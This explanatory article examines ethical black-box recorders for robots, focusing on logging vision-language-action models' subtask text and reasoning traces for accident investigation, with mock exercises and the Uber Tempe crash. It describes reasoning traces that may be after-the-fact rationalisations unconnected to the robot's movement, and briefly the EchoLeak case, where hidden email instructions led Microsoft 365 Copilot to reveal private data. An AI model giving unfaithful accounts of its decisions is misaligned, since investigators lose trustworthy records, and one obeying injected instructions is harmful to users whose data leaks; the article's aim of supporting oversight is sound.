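# Recording a robot's intermediate language as an ethical black box for incident investigation

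## What is an ethical black box, and what text can a robot record?

An ethical black box (EBB) is a robot's equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It securely stores time-stamped data on what the robot sensed and decided and how it moved, for investigators to use after an accident or near miss. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the EBB in 2017, and Winfield, van Maris and colleagues drafted a standard for it in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). They call it "ethical" because they think it irresponsible to deploy a social robot, one that interacts directly with people, without such a recorder. Many robots now run on learned models that write short pieces of text before the robot moves, and that text is an obvious thing to record.

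In an invented example, a woman tells her home robot to clear the table after breakfast. The robot lifts a mug still full of hot tea, tips it and scalds her forearm. The log for that moment contains one line of text, "pick up the mug".

Anyone investigating this will want to know three things: what happened, which part of the robot failed, and who should explain the harm and answer for it. The first is a matter of plain fact, such as how full the mug was, where her arm lay, and whether the gripper slipped or the wrist turned too fast. The second is harder. Perhaps the cameras never showed the tea, or the software that picks the next step should have made the robot ask her before it went near a full mug. Or perhaps that software picked a sensible step and the software that moves the arm carried it out badly. Fault attribution means finding the component, or the input to it, that led to the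 harm. The third question is about accountability, and the answer could be the manufacturer, another company that supplied the software, or whoever set the robot up in that kitchen. Knowing which part failed does not settle who is accountable. If the arm's software was at fault, the person who should answer may be a manager who shipped it knowing that nobody had tried it on hot drinks.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged a mock accident for *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. The investigators asked what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat, and they considered the recorder's data alongside witness accounts. Asking why included attributing fault. Accountability is a separate question, although the 2022 draft also lists establishing it as a purpose of an EBB.

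An investigator can learn very little of this from the kitchen log line alone. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use a similar case, in which a gripper closes on a cup without securing it. A record of that event shows only the outcome. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. An investigator would need evidence from each component involved to tell these causes apart.

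### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Sa, Park and colleagues (2026) divide the typical design into three parts in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*. A visual encoder converts the camera image into a form the rest of the network can use. The vision-language model combines this with the instruction and, in many robots, with readings of the joint positions. An action head turns the result into movement commands. Given a picture of a towel on a table and the words "fold the towel", the model produces commands that move both arms to opposite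 edges of the towel and bring the edges together.

Most recent VLA models for handling objects output these commands in action chunks, short sequences produced all at once. Large networks are slow to run, and chunking lets one run produce many steps of movement. It also makes the motion smoother. Motor controllers carry out the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the cycle starts again. The robot often completes a whole chunk without using new images, so in the kitchen the tea could have spilled halfway through a movement that the model had output before the mug left the table.

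Many of these systems write text after receiving the instruction and before producing the chunk. Subtask text is a short command for the next step, such as "open the fridge door" when the robot is cleaning a kitchen. A reasoning trace is longer. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes one method of producing such traces, embodied chain-of-thought, which trains a model to write out a plan, subtasks, motions, the positions of objects in the image and the position of the gripper before it acts. Subtask text and reasoning traces together make up the robot's intermediate language.

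Where a high-level stage picks the next step and a low-level stage turns it into movement, the system is a hierarchical VLA. Kadam and Parsa split it into two models, one feeding the other. In simplified notation:

$$z \sim \text{High}(\text{instruction},\ \text{images so far})$$

$$A \sim \text{Low}(z,\ \text{current images},\ \text{joint readings})$$

The high-level stage takes the instruction ("clear the table") and the images so far, and outputs an intermediate $z$. The low-level stage takes $z$, the current images and the joint readings, and outputs the action chunk $A$. The sign $\sim$ means each stage draws its output from a probability distribution. In the scalding case, $z$ was "pick up the mug".

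The images appear in both halves of the formula because "pick up the mug" does not give the mug's position, and the low-level stage must find it by camera. The recorded words are therefore only one of the inputs to the movement, and they leave many details open. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) point out in *π0.7*, a paper on a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. Their model can also take a generated picture of how the scene should look a little later, which fills in some of what the words omit. Similarly, "pick up the mug" does not specify how level to keep a full mug.

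### Who writes the text, if anyone does

How much intermediate language there is to record depends on how the developers put the robot together. Three arrangements cover most of the ground.

**Some robots use a planner that sends text to a controller.** A current example is Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, which Hansen and Xu (2026) announced in July in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. It takes in text, images, video and audio and outputs text, while a lower-level VLA model connected by the developer controls the robot's movements. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* describes how an earlier model in the same family breaks "clean up the table" into a plan, then calls a VLA model, a specialised grasping model or the robot's own hardware interface. The planner and the controller are separate programs, possibly from separate companies,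 and a recorder can copy the text that passes between them.

Matching those words to the robot's movements takes more care than copying them. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes a system in which the planner writes its current subtask to a buffer about twice a second, and the controller reads the latest entry only when it begins a new action chunk. A line written at 08:14:07 may have had no effect until the next chunk began, so an investigator who matched words to movements by timestamp alone could blame the wrong line.

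The controller may also receive language that didn't come from the planner. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the planner's subtask becomes the controller's language command. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), the controller receives both the planner's short instruction and the user's original one. In a home robot with the second design, the controller would have received both "clear the table" and "pick up the mug", and a log of the planner's output alone would omit the user's instruction to clear the table.

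**Some robots use one model that writes text and then acts.** Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google DeepMind released in September 2025, generates reasoning in natural language before it takes an action. In Physical Intelligence's π0.5, also from 2025, a single network predicts a brief text subtask and then the actions. Because the text doesn't pass between two programs, a recorder can't intercept it there, so the developers have to make it available to the recorder. According to Kadam and Parsa, the navigation model VLingNav reasons in text only when it needs to, so a gap in its log would not be a sign that the recorder was broken.

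π0.7 complicates the picture. Its subtask text can come from a learned high-level model or from a person who coaches the robot step by step, and its training also prepared it to run with no subtask text at all. On a robot like this, "pick up the mug" could be the machine's own output or the householder's words. That bears directly on who should answer for the burn, so a useful log would have to mark where each line came from.

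**Helix 02 writes no readable text.** Figure introduced this model for its humanoid robot in January 2026. Its upper layer interprets the scene and the language, and its lower layer sets targets for the joints. *Introducing Helix 02* describes what the upper layer passes to the lower one as a sequence of "semantic latents", which are lists of numbers internal to the network. The announcement illustrates the upper layer's range with commands such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", which look like subtask text, but the lower layer receives no such sentence. A recorder could store the numbers, but an investigator would not be able to read them.

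Some developers remove the text to save time. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) describes a method that uses reasoning text during training to shape the model's internal representations, then discards the components that handle this text before the robot is deployed. Written reasoning may therefore have influenced the robot's behaviour even though the robot produces no reasoning text for an investigator to read. Other systems produce intermediate outputs that a person can inspect but that are not language. For example, a system called HAMSTER draws the path that the robot's hand should follow, and a separate low-level model follows the drawing.

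### Why investigators would want the words

The advantage of recording text is clearest in comparison with the other data a recorder would hold. For a two-armed robot, Sa and colleagues give typical figures of 50 steps in an action chunk and 16 numbers in each step, which makes 800 numbers per chunk, while "pick up the mug" is four words. Helix 02's lower layer sets joint targets 200 times a second, so it would produce 2,000 sets of them in ten seconds at the breakfast table. A planner that writes twice a second would produce about twenty lines in that time, which a judge or an insurance assessor can read. If each line has a timestamp, an investigator can also find when "wipe the table" changed to "pick up the mug" and go straight to the video and motor data from just before and after.

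This text also resembles an entry in the draft EBB standard by Winfield and colleagues, which has a field for the robot's decision and, optionally, the reason for it. Their example records a wheeled robot turning left, with "obstacle detected" as the reason. In a hand-written control program, the same branch of code that turns the wheels can log that phrase, which ties the reason to the movement. A VLA model has no such branch, and the closest it comes to filling that field is its subtask text or reasoning trace. But the model generates this text much as a chatbot generates a reply, and nothing in the design guarantees that the stated reason had anything to do with the movement.

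Calling the log accurate can mean two things. One is consistency, which is agreement between the recorded text and what the robot did, judged from the record alone. The logged text is "pick up the mug" and the video shows the arm picking up a mug, so the two are consistent. They would have been just as consistent if nothing had spilled.

Causal faithfulness means that the text helped to produce the action, so changing the text would change the action accordingly. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, explain it with a self-driving car. The model writes "lane keeping" and plans a path that stays in the lane. Suppose someone replaces those words with "turn right" but leaves the camera images unchanged. If the words influence the action, the new path bends to the right. If the path still stays in the lane, it came from something other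 than the words, probably directly from the images.

Foutter and colleagues' strict definition goes further, requiring the text to be the only route by which the images can influence the movement. A robot arm could hardly meet that standard with a command as short as "pick up the mug", since it needs the images to find the mug. For such a robot, it is more sensible to test the looser requirement that the words affected the movement in the right way.

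Consistency is much easier to check than causal faithfulness, but it does not prove that a text is faithful. Foutter and colleagues note that a model can compute its movement along a path that bypasses the text entirely and still write text that fits, which makes the text a rationalisation after the fact. A real mismatch does rule faithfulness out, because under the strict definition a faithful text always matches the action. Mismatches are enough of a problem that some researchers filter out action sequences that contradict the written plan.

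In the case of the woman with the scalded arm, the difference affects where the investigator looks next. If "pick up the mug" caused the reach, then choosing that step contributed to the burn, and whatever wrote the line may be at fault. If the arm would have reached for the mug regardless of the text, the written step explains little, and the investigator should concentrate on the part of the system that produced the action chunk. The log contains the same four words in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to rerun the model on the same inputs with different words, which is called a substitution test here.

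## What did Winfield and Jirotka propose, and how has it been tried?

Winfield and Jirotka presented the idea in July 2017, at a robotics conference at the University of Surrey. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), they argued that an investigator would need a continuous record of a robot's sensor readings and internal state to discover how and why it caused an accident, and therefore to establish who was accountable. They also thought that robots were unlikely to win public trust without this kind of transparency.

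Winfield (2017) claimed in *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, a blog post about the paper, that it will be impossible to investigate robot accidents properly without a recorder. The history of aviation suggests that this is an overstatement. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues note in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) that the world's first national agency for investigating air accidents dates from 1915. Flight data recorders only reached larger aircraft in 1958, so investigators worked without them for four decades.

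Still, a robot accident is in one respect harder to investigate than an early aeroplane crash, because a decision in software, unlike a cracked wing, leaves nothing to examine unless something records it. By 2022 Winfield and colleagues had softened the claim to "difficult, if not impossible", which seems about right.

### Borrowing from aviation

Webb, Jirotka and colleagues explain in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* why the team chose aviation as its model. They expected some encounters between people and social robots to go badly and damage public trust, so they looked for an industry that people already trusted and asked what it did after accidents.

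Early flight data recorders stored the time, navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including conditions inside and outside the aircraft, the state of its components, and autopilot settings such as the selected heading, speed and altitude.

The autopilot settings are the closest thing in that list to a robot's subtask text. If the selected altitude was 10,000 feet and the aircraft levelled off at 8,000, an investigator knows that the aircraft did not follow the setting and can look for the reason. Engineers built the autopilot to use the selected altitude to control the aircraft, but a VLA model may or may not use the text it has just produced, such as "pick up the mug".

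Aircraft also carry a cockpit voice recorder, which preserves the pilots' conversation. The commands that pass from a robot's planner to its controller are a bit like that conversation. The comparison is limited because an investigator can ask a surviving pilot what a remark meant, while any answer from a robot's planner would be newly generated text, open to the same doubts as the original command.

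Webb and colleagues hoped that a robot with an EBB would one day explain itself in ordinary language, but they wrote that nobody should take such an account at face value. In their view, the recorder makes robots safer only as part of an investigation, in which people compare its data with what witnesses and experts tell them. Aviation has had a century to develop that process, including rules that keep safety investigations separate from attempts to assign blame.

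In 2020 Winfield and colleagues knew of no framework for investigating accidents with social robots, such as those in homes and shops, and found very little data on how often such accidents happen. They knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because a national newspaper covered it. If a home robot had hurt someone, the family would have had to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why, and the manufacturer might not have had the tools to find out.

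### What "ethical" refers to

"Ethical" in the name refers to the duty to fit a recorder, not to the contents of the recording, so a robot vacuum cleaner with no ethical rules in its software could carry an EBB.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes an early version of the idea for robots with an ethical governor, a part of the software that applies ethical rules to the robot's choices. Some governors do this by simulating what would happen next. According to the paper, the most important thing for an EBB to store is the governor's internal state. An investigator could use the sequence of states from the moments before an accident to discover exactly why the robot made the wrong decision.

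This is believable for a governor that works from written rules. Suppose the robot that scalded the woman at breakfast had a rule against carrying hot liquid within half a metre of a person, and its log recorded her arm as 0.7 metres away. The investigator would then know that the rule was in force and that the distance estimate was wrong.

A VLA model doesn't choose its movements by working through a list of written rules, so there is no equivalent state to record. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* warns that a learned system may weigh a million features of its input, and that any explanation short enough for a person to read has to leave out nearly all of them. This warning applies directly to reasoning traces. The paper also leaves open whether people can follow the logic a learned system really uses, or whether any explanation would be constructed after the fact. So in the year Winfield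 and Jirotka made their proposal, there was already a published reason to doubt that a readable account of a learned robot's decision would be true.

### The 2022 draft standard

The practical work came out of RoboTIPS, a British research project led by Jirotka, with Winfield as co-investigator. It ran from March 2019 to February 2024, according to RoboTIPS's *Project information*. The team built trial recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, before it wrote a standard, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

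The draft by Winfield and colleagues describes a software module that runs alongside the robot's control program or connects to it over a network. They labelled it version 0.1 and asked for comments. The Responsible Technology Institute reports that the project also presented it to robotics experts and policymakers at a roundtable with a UK parliamentary group.

An EBB that follows the draft holds three types of record:

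- A single "meta data" record identifies the robot. It must include the robot's name, its manufacturer, and the name and contact details of a responsible person. The operator, version number and serial number are optional.
- A single "data data" record describes the contents of the recorder, with the number of records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
- Many "robot data" records hold what the robot sensed, decided and did.

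The requirement to name a person gives an investigator someone to contact, but it does not settle who is accountable. In the draft's example, the named person is Winfield, although another company made the robot and a university laboratory operated it.

The recorder has a fixed number of slots for robot data. When they are full, it overwrites the oldest record first, so it always holds the most recent activity. The amount of time it covers depends on the storage. The draft's example mentions 400 records, which would cover a little over 13 minutes at one record every two seconds. An aircraft's recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours, while one in a car may keep as little as 30 seconds. So short a record would be a problem in a home. If the kitchen robot kept clearing the table while someone ran cold water over the burn, the recorder could overwrite the data from the accident within a quarter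 of an hour.

Each record ends with a checksum, a short code that the recorder computes from the record's contents. If a stored record no longer matches its checksum, something has changed it. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic method, which will catch accidental damage but not forgery, because a forger can alter the record and compute a new checksum to match. The draft also calls for a 64-bit code but allows only eight hexadecimal characters to store it, which is room for 32 bits.

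Data flows only from the robot to the recorder. The recorder must not affect how the robot operates, partly because a safety device should not be able to cause an accident. The team also had in mind a robot that can answer the question "Why did you just do that?" To answer from the log, the robot would have to read its own recorder, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this would break the rule.

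The draft's default timings suit a slow robot. It suggests recording motor positions and short-range sensors about once every two seconds, camera images about once every ten seconds or less often, and a user's commands whenever they occur. In two seconds, Figure's Helix 02 would set its joint targets 400 times, and its arm could spill a full mug without the motor data recording it. A manufacturer could record far more often, but the defaults fall far short of what a fast learned robot needs.

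### Where the robot's words would go

Intermediate language would fit in the draft's decC field, which stores the robot's decision as a four-digit code and the reason for it as text.

Winfield sketched an early version in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), while writing a recorder for the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot. A decision could consist of 2 for "turn left", then 40 for the number of degrees, then the words "avoid obstacle right". In the 2022 draft, the entry for the wheeled robot's left turn is "0020:obstacle detected".

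The rest of that example record gives an investigator some means of checking the reason. Six of the robot's eight infrared sensors read 0.05, while the other two, which are consecutively numbered, read 0.23 and 0.15. Those readings fit an object close to one part of the robot. The record also gives the positions of both wheels. The entries are simple enough for an investigator to compare the reason with the evidence for it and the resulting movement.

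A version for the kitchen robot might look like this. The field names and their uses come from the draft, and the entries are invented.

| Field | What it stores | Kitchen entry |
|---|---|---|
| txtC | A text command to the robot, either typed or transcribed from speech | clear the table |
| decC | A decision code and an optional reason | 0031:pick up the mug |
| txtR | The robot's text reply to the user | (none) |
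| actD | The position that the control system demanded of a motor | wrist, 12 degrees |
| actV | The motor's actual position | wrist, 31 degrees |
| camF | A still image from a camera | the table at 08:14:05 |

Having separate fields for the user's instruction and the robot's subtask is useful because an investigator would not confuse "clear the table" with "pick up the mug". On a robot like π0.7, where a person can supply the subtasks, the separate fields could also show who wrote the subtask. Recording both the demanded and the actual position of each motor also helps. In the invented entries, the control system commanded a 12-degree turn of the wrist but the wrist turned 31 degrees, so an investigator would look at the motor or whatever was pushing on it rather than at the recorded words.

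The fit is awkward, however, because in the draft the decision is a number from a list that the manufacturer draws up in advance, and the text is the reason for it. That works for a robot with a few dozen possible decisions, but a model that can write any sentence has no fixed list to number, and a sentence like "Pick up the mug" is itself the decision. A manufacturer could invent one code that means "see the text", as in the table, but the decision would then fill the field meant for the reason. A reasoning trace would have to go somewhere else, perhaps in a field that the draft leaves for manufacturers to define. Each company would probably solve this differently, and investigators would lose much of the benefit of a standard.

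A single record can hold almost 100 million characters, which is enough for long text. But the draft limits text to ASCII, the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and symbols, so a robot that reasons in Chinese could not store its words as written.

A bigger weakness is that decC is optional, as are the fields for motors, cameras and commands. The draft requires a robot data record to contain only times, the record's size and a checksum, so a manufacturer could comply without recording any decisions. The draft also leaves out information specific to a learned robot, such as which version of the model was running.

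### Rose and the missing alarm

An investigator also needs a method for reasoning from the data to a cause. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues proposed using why-because analysis, which Ladkin and colleagues had developed for accidents in complex systems of people and machines.

The investigators first gather all the evidence they can, including witness statements, recorder data and physical evidence. They work out the facts, looking for physical evidence to back up what witnesses say. Then they list which facts led to which outcomes. The list includes "unevents", things that should have happened but did not, such as an alarm that never sounded. Finally, they draw a graph with the accident at the top and its causes underneath, and keep asking why until they reach the bottom of the graph.

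To check a link in the graph, they apply a counterfactual test, asking whether the effect would still have happened without the supposed cause. If it would, the cause was not necessary, and the link needs another look.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case. Rose, an elderly woman, lives alone with a care robot in a flat full of sensors. She climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard, slips, and lies on the kitchen floor until a neighbour happens to call round. The robot should have detected the fall and raised the alarm, but a paramedic finds it wandering between the kitchen and the living room.

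The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the retirement complex. They learn that Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, and that she was too weak after the fall for the robot to hear her from more than two metres away. The cleaner mentions wiping the robot all over with disinfectant every week.

The EBB holds data from the previous 24 hours, which shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home hub, the device that links it to the sensors in the flat. One of these gaps coincided with the fall. The robot's camera and navigation sensors were also producing errors, almost certainly because of the disinfectant. The EBB has no entry for the fall, but it did record several spoken requests from the robot for help with its connection, probably made to a woman who didn't understand them.

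The resulting graph has two accidents at the top, Rose's fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. The robot did not cause the fall. The failed alarm has several apparent causes, which the counterfactual test helps to sort. The alarm would not have gone out even if Rose had worn the bracelet, because the bracelet also sends its signal through the hub. If the robot had been close enough to hear her, or its sensors had been clean, it still could not have called anyone. But if the hub connection had worked, the robot would have received data from the flat's sensors and would probably have raised the alarm.

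The test has to be used with care, since the forgotten bracelet fails it only because the hub had already stopped working. If the hub had been working, the same lapse could have mattered a great deal, so it makes sense that the graph includes it. The main recommendations were to give the robot a backup link over the mobile phone network and to have it report connection faults to an engineer instead of Rose.

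Nobody the investigators interviewed could have told them when the connection failed. The robot's requests for help are also good evidence, because they show that the robot detected the fault and alerted the wrong person, whatever process inside the robot produced the words. Nobody hears subtask text, so its value to an investigator depends on whether it was related to the robot's movement.

The substitution test is a counterfactual test of that link. An investigator can work out the result for Rose's hub from the system's structure, but for a neural network, someone has to rerun the model.

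Rose's case illustrates the method but cannot establish how well it works, because the authors invented both the evidence and the solution. To learn more, they had to give a recorder to investigators who did not know the answer.

### The mock accidents

By early 2020, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues had proposed acting out an accident like Rose's in a studio flat, with an actor as the 85-year-old user and a real healthcare professional as the paramedic (*What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, 2020). Outside investigators would then have a day to work out what had happened. One open question was how much of the conversation between the person and the robot an ethical black box needs to store.

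RoboTIPS describes two exercises that followed. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with a Pepper humanoid robot in the role of a care robot. Two investigators inspected the scene, questioned witnesses and examined the logs, and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. The second exercise, in June 2023, involved a girl who had become attached to a robot dog and a software virus that changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation, and the investigators again found the cause.

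A third exercise, in February 2024, has the most detailed published account. Winfield and colleagues used a powered exoskeleton from Tribonix that a person wears on the arms to help with lifting. Once a second, its recorder stored 12 values: electrical readings from the biceps and triceps of both arms, the signals that switched on the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

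In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to stack boxes in a warehouse while Mike supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike thinks Paul used the machine's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Mike goes home, and Paul carries on alone against his manager's advice. A box then falls on Paul's face and knocks him out. Paul later says that the exoskeleton stopped responding and that he couldn't raise his hands to protect himself. The manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

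Most of the volunteers knew only their own parts, so that they would react naturally. The two investigators arrived afterwards and knew nothing except the type of robot. They visited the scene, interviewed everyone and then opened the log.

The log made a real difference in the case of the falling box, where Paul and the manager had given conflicting explanations and each had a reason to prefer his own. The recorder showed every value dropping to zero at the time of the accident, from which the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it as part of the story. The investigators also found causes that were not in the log, including Paul's decision to work without a supervisor.

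The investigators never established whether Mike was pushed or tripped during the scuffle. The log contained no arm movements by the exoskeleton at that moment, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed him. But they could not be confident of this, because a minor fault that day meant the recorder had captured nothing from the muscle sensors.

The paper describes the zeros as clear and unambiguous evidence of a power failure, which is hard to reconcile with one of its own recommendations. The investigators pointed out afterwards that a row of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed, and they asked for a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot was switched on and working. Part of the recording had in fact failed that day. A gap in a robot's subtask text would raise the same doubt.

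The investigators also found the muscle and control data hard to interpret and wanted a tool that would plot it or play it back. They wished they had read the log before the interviews so that they could have asked better questions. But they saw a danger in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive and still mislead if it records only part of what happened.

That danger seems greater for words than for numbers. People need an expert to explain torque values before they can draw conclusions from them, but anyone can read "pick up the mug" and feel they know what the robot was trying to do. An investigator who reads that line first may spend the interviews trying to confirm it.

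The exercises are encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the EBB. There were only three, and the published accounts do not describe a second team investigating the same accident without the log, so it is difficult to say how much the recorder added. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had also co-written the 2020 plan, under which no project researchers were to take part. Macrae did not know the story in advance, but had helped to design the approach and so was perhaps more likely than most to find the recorder useful.

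### A real investigation: the Uber crash

In at least one real case, a machine's recorded interpretation of a scene helped to explain a death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

The car did not have an EBB, but it was a prototype, and Uber recorded a great deal of data for its own engineers. The data included the category the software assigned to each object it detected and the path it expected the object to take. The NTSB used the data to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman.

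| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | not moving, partly in the car's path |
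| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Investigators would have known from the car's speed and sensor readings alone that it detected someone more than five seconds ahead and failed to brake for her, but the categories helped them see why. Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. Each time the software reclassified the woman as a "vehicle" or a "bicycle", it in effect treated her as a new object with no history of crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

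The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the woman would have required harder braking than the design allowed. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and it expected the operator to step in. The operator had been looking down, and took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

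A slower recording might have missed the repeated switching. The draft EBB standard has no default rate for decisions, but if Uber had logged categories every two seconds, the draft's rate for motors, it would have captured at most three entries between the first detection and the impact.

However, the table alone does not explain the crash, because it does not show that a change of category erased the object's history. To learn how the software worked, the investigators depended on Uber, which supplied the data and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the events. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists an Uber executive and a Volvo director alongside the NTSB's investigator in the group that examined the automation. This is a sensible way to get technical help, but it made a company with a great deal at stake the main source of information about its own system.

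Many of the NTSB's findings would not appear in a record of the software's decisions. Video from inside the car showed where the operator was looking, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for cutting the number in each car from two to one.

The word "bicycle" in Uber's log was a value that the next part of the program used to predict a path, so the investigators could follow its effects through the design. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes. Engineers can make such a precise repair when they know that a recorded value had a particular effect. With a robot's intermediate language, there is no guarantee that a recorded line of subtask text had a particular effect on what the robot did.

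The published accounts of these investigations do not mention subtask text. Uber's car logged categories from a short list, the Pepper followed a predefined behaviour, and the exoskeleton recorded numbers. It is unclear whether any public investigation of a learned robot has relied on such text.

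## What would a recorder have to store to reconstruct a learned robot's decision?

The draft EBB standard allows a recorder to store a learned robot's text, but it omits much of what an investigator would need to trace how that text led to a movement. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a fuller list for software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by browsing the web, running code or operating other programs. The paper starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the evidence that would reveal each one.

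Ezell and colleagues sort the causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request). Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, interpret, decide or act, though the term doesn't assume that agents think as people do. All three could have contributed to the burn in the kitchen: training data with no hot drinks (a system factor), steam on a camera lens (a contextual factor) and the choice to lift a full mug (a cognitive error).

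To test these possibilities, an investigator would want the timestamped inputs and outputs of every component, including any reasoning traces. The investigator would also want documentation, a log of changes to each version of the system, and details of the agent's tools, such as the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the agent used it. Random seeds and similar settings would be needed mainly to reconstruct the incident. Ezell and colleagues expect reasoning traces to help with all three groups of causes, though they too warn that a trace may not be faithful.

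Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their case study, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices left out the details that would explain why the model followed the instructions. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the prompts and outputs at each stage, any reasoning traces, and a record of what Microsoft changed.

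Most of this carries over to robots, since a robot's planner is much like a software agent that has an arm as one of its tools. The physical world is harder to record, though. A log can hold a web page or a mouse click completely because both are already data, but it can hold only measurements of a mug of tea. If no sensor measured how full the mug was, an investigator can at best look at the images. The list also includes little about timing beyond timestamps. That may be enough for an agent that writes a line of reasoning and then clicks a button, but a robot can issue hundreds of motor commands for one line of text.

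### A record of one decision

A sensible unit for a robot's record is one action chunk, because the model outputs one chunk per run. The table gives invented entries for the chunk in progress when the tea spilled.

| Field | Kitchen entry | What an investigator could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| User instruction | "clear the table" | Whether anyone asked the robot to move things |
| System prompt | version 12, with no mention of hot drinks | What standing instructions the developer gave |
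| Images and joint readings given to the model | three images from 08:14:06.7 and 14 joint angles | Whether the tea and her arm were in view |
| Stored memory | "mug: empty" | Whether an earlier mistake carried over |
| Subtask text | line 41, "pick up the mug" | Which step the low-level stage received |
| Reasoning trace | "The mug is empty and can go in the sink" | What grounds the model gave, and whether the images contradict them |
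| Action chunk before the safety filter | wrist, 12 degrees | What movement the model produced |
| Action chunk after the safety filter | wrist, 12 degrees | Whether the filter changed or blocked it |
| Measured motion | wrist, 31 degrees | What the arm did |
| Model version and computer | low-level model 3.2, onboard processor | Which model to run again, and on what |
| Sampling settings and random seed | seed 5512 | Whether chance affected the movement |
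| Human override | none | Whether a person was moving the arm |

The system prompt is easy to overlook because users never see it. Ezell and colleagues mention an incident in May 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said someone had modified the system prompt. An investigator with only the users' questions and the chatbot's answers could have spent a long time looking for the fault in the training data.

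A recorder would also have to store the robot's memory, for a similar reason. *Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes software for a two-armed robot that looks through closed drawers for a spice. The robot keeps a short list of facts, such as whether a given drawer contains the spice. When the researchers removed this memory, the robot searched the first drawer over and over. The images alone would not explain that behaviour. If a robot tipped a full mug because its memory listed the mug as empty, the images alone would not explain that either.

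The recorder has to copy the inputs as they enter the model, after any image cropping or resizing. Ordinary logging can miss these inputs. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) describes a system that automatically logs each component's inputs and outputs. If a component assembles a prompt internally and sends it to a language model, the log includes the prompt and the raw reply only if the component's author chose to record them. Without them, an investigator might be able to trace the problem only as far as the planner.

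At least one robot in use outside the laboratory already keeps part of such a record. *Harness Robotic OS* (Yan, Heng and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that patrols a housing estate and looks for hazards such as blocked fire exits. Its software links each image to the robot's position, the time, the stopping point and the mission before sending it to a vision-language model. It keeps the original image and the model's response so that someone can check or repeat the judgement later. Recording this robot is easier than recording the kitchen robot, because the model writes hazard reports and does not help control the legs.

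The record should keep the proposed movement separate from the one that took place, as the draft standard does for motors. *LogLook* (2026) describes a robot log with one line per command. Each line gives the command and then the opening of the fingers and the height of the hand, measured straight afterwards, or "NOT EXECUTED" if the motion planner rejected the command. The record should also include the units, because an investigator can't interpret a logged action of 0.4 without knowing the scale. The simulated household robots in *BiGym 2.0* (2026) produce actions on a normalised scale, and the recordings also give the physical values.

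Human overrides can account for much of a robot's apparent skill. Zhao and colleagues' robot averaged 73% progress on the spice task alone and 100% when a person could take over through a handheld controller. Their software logs the person's commands alongside the robot's. Without a record of the person's commands, an investigator could blame the model for a movement that the person made, or the reverse.

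### Matching the words to the movement

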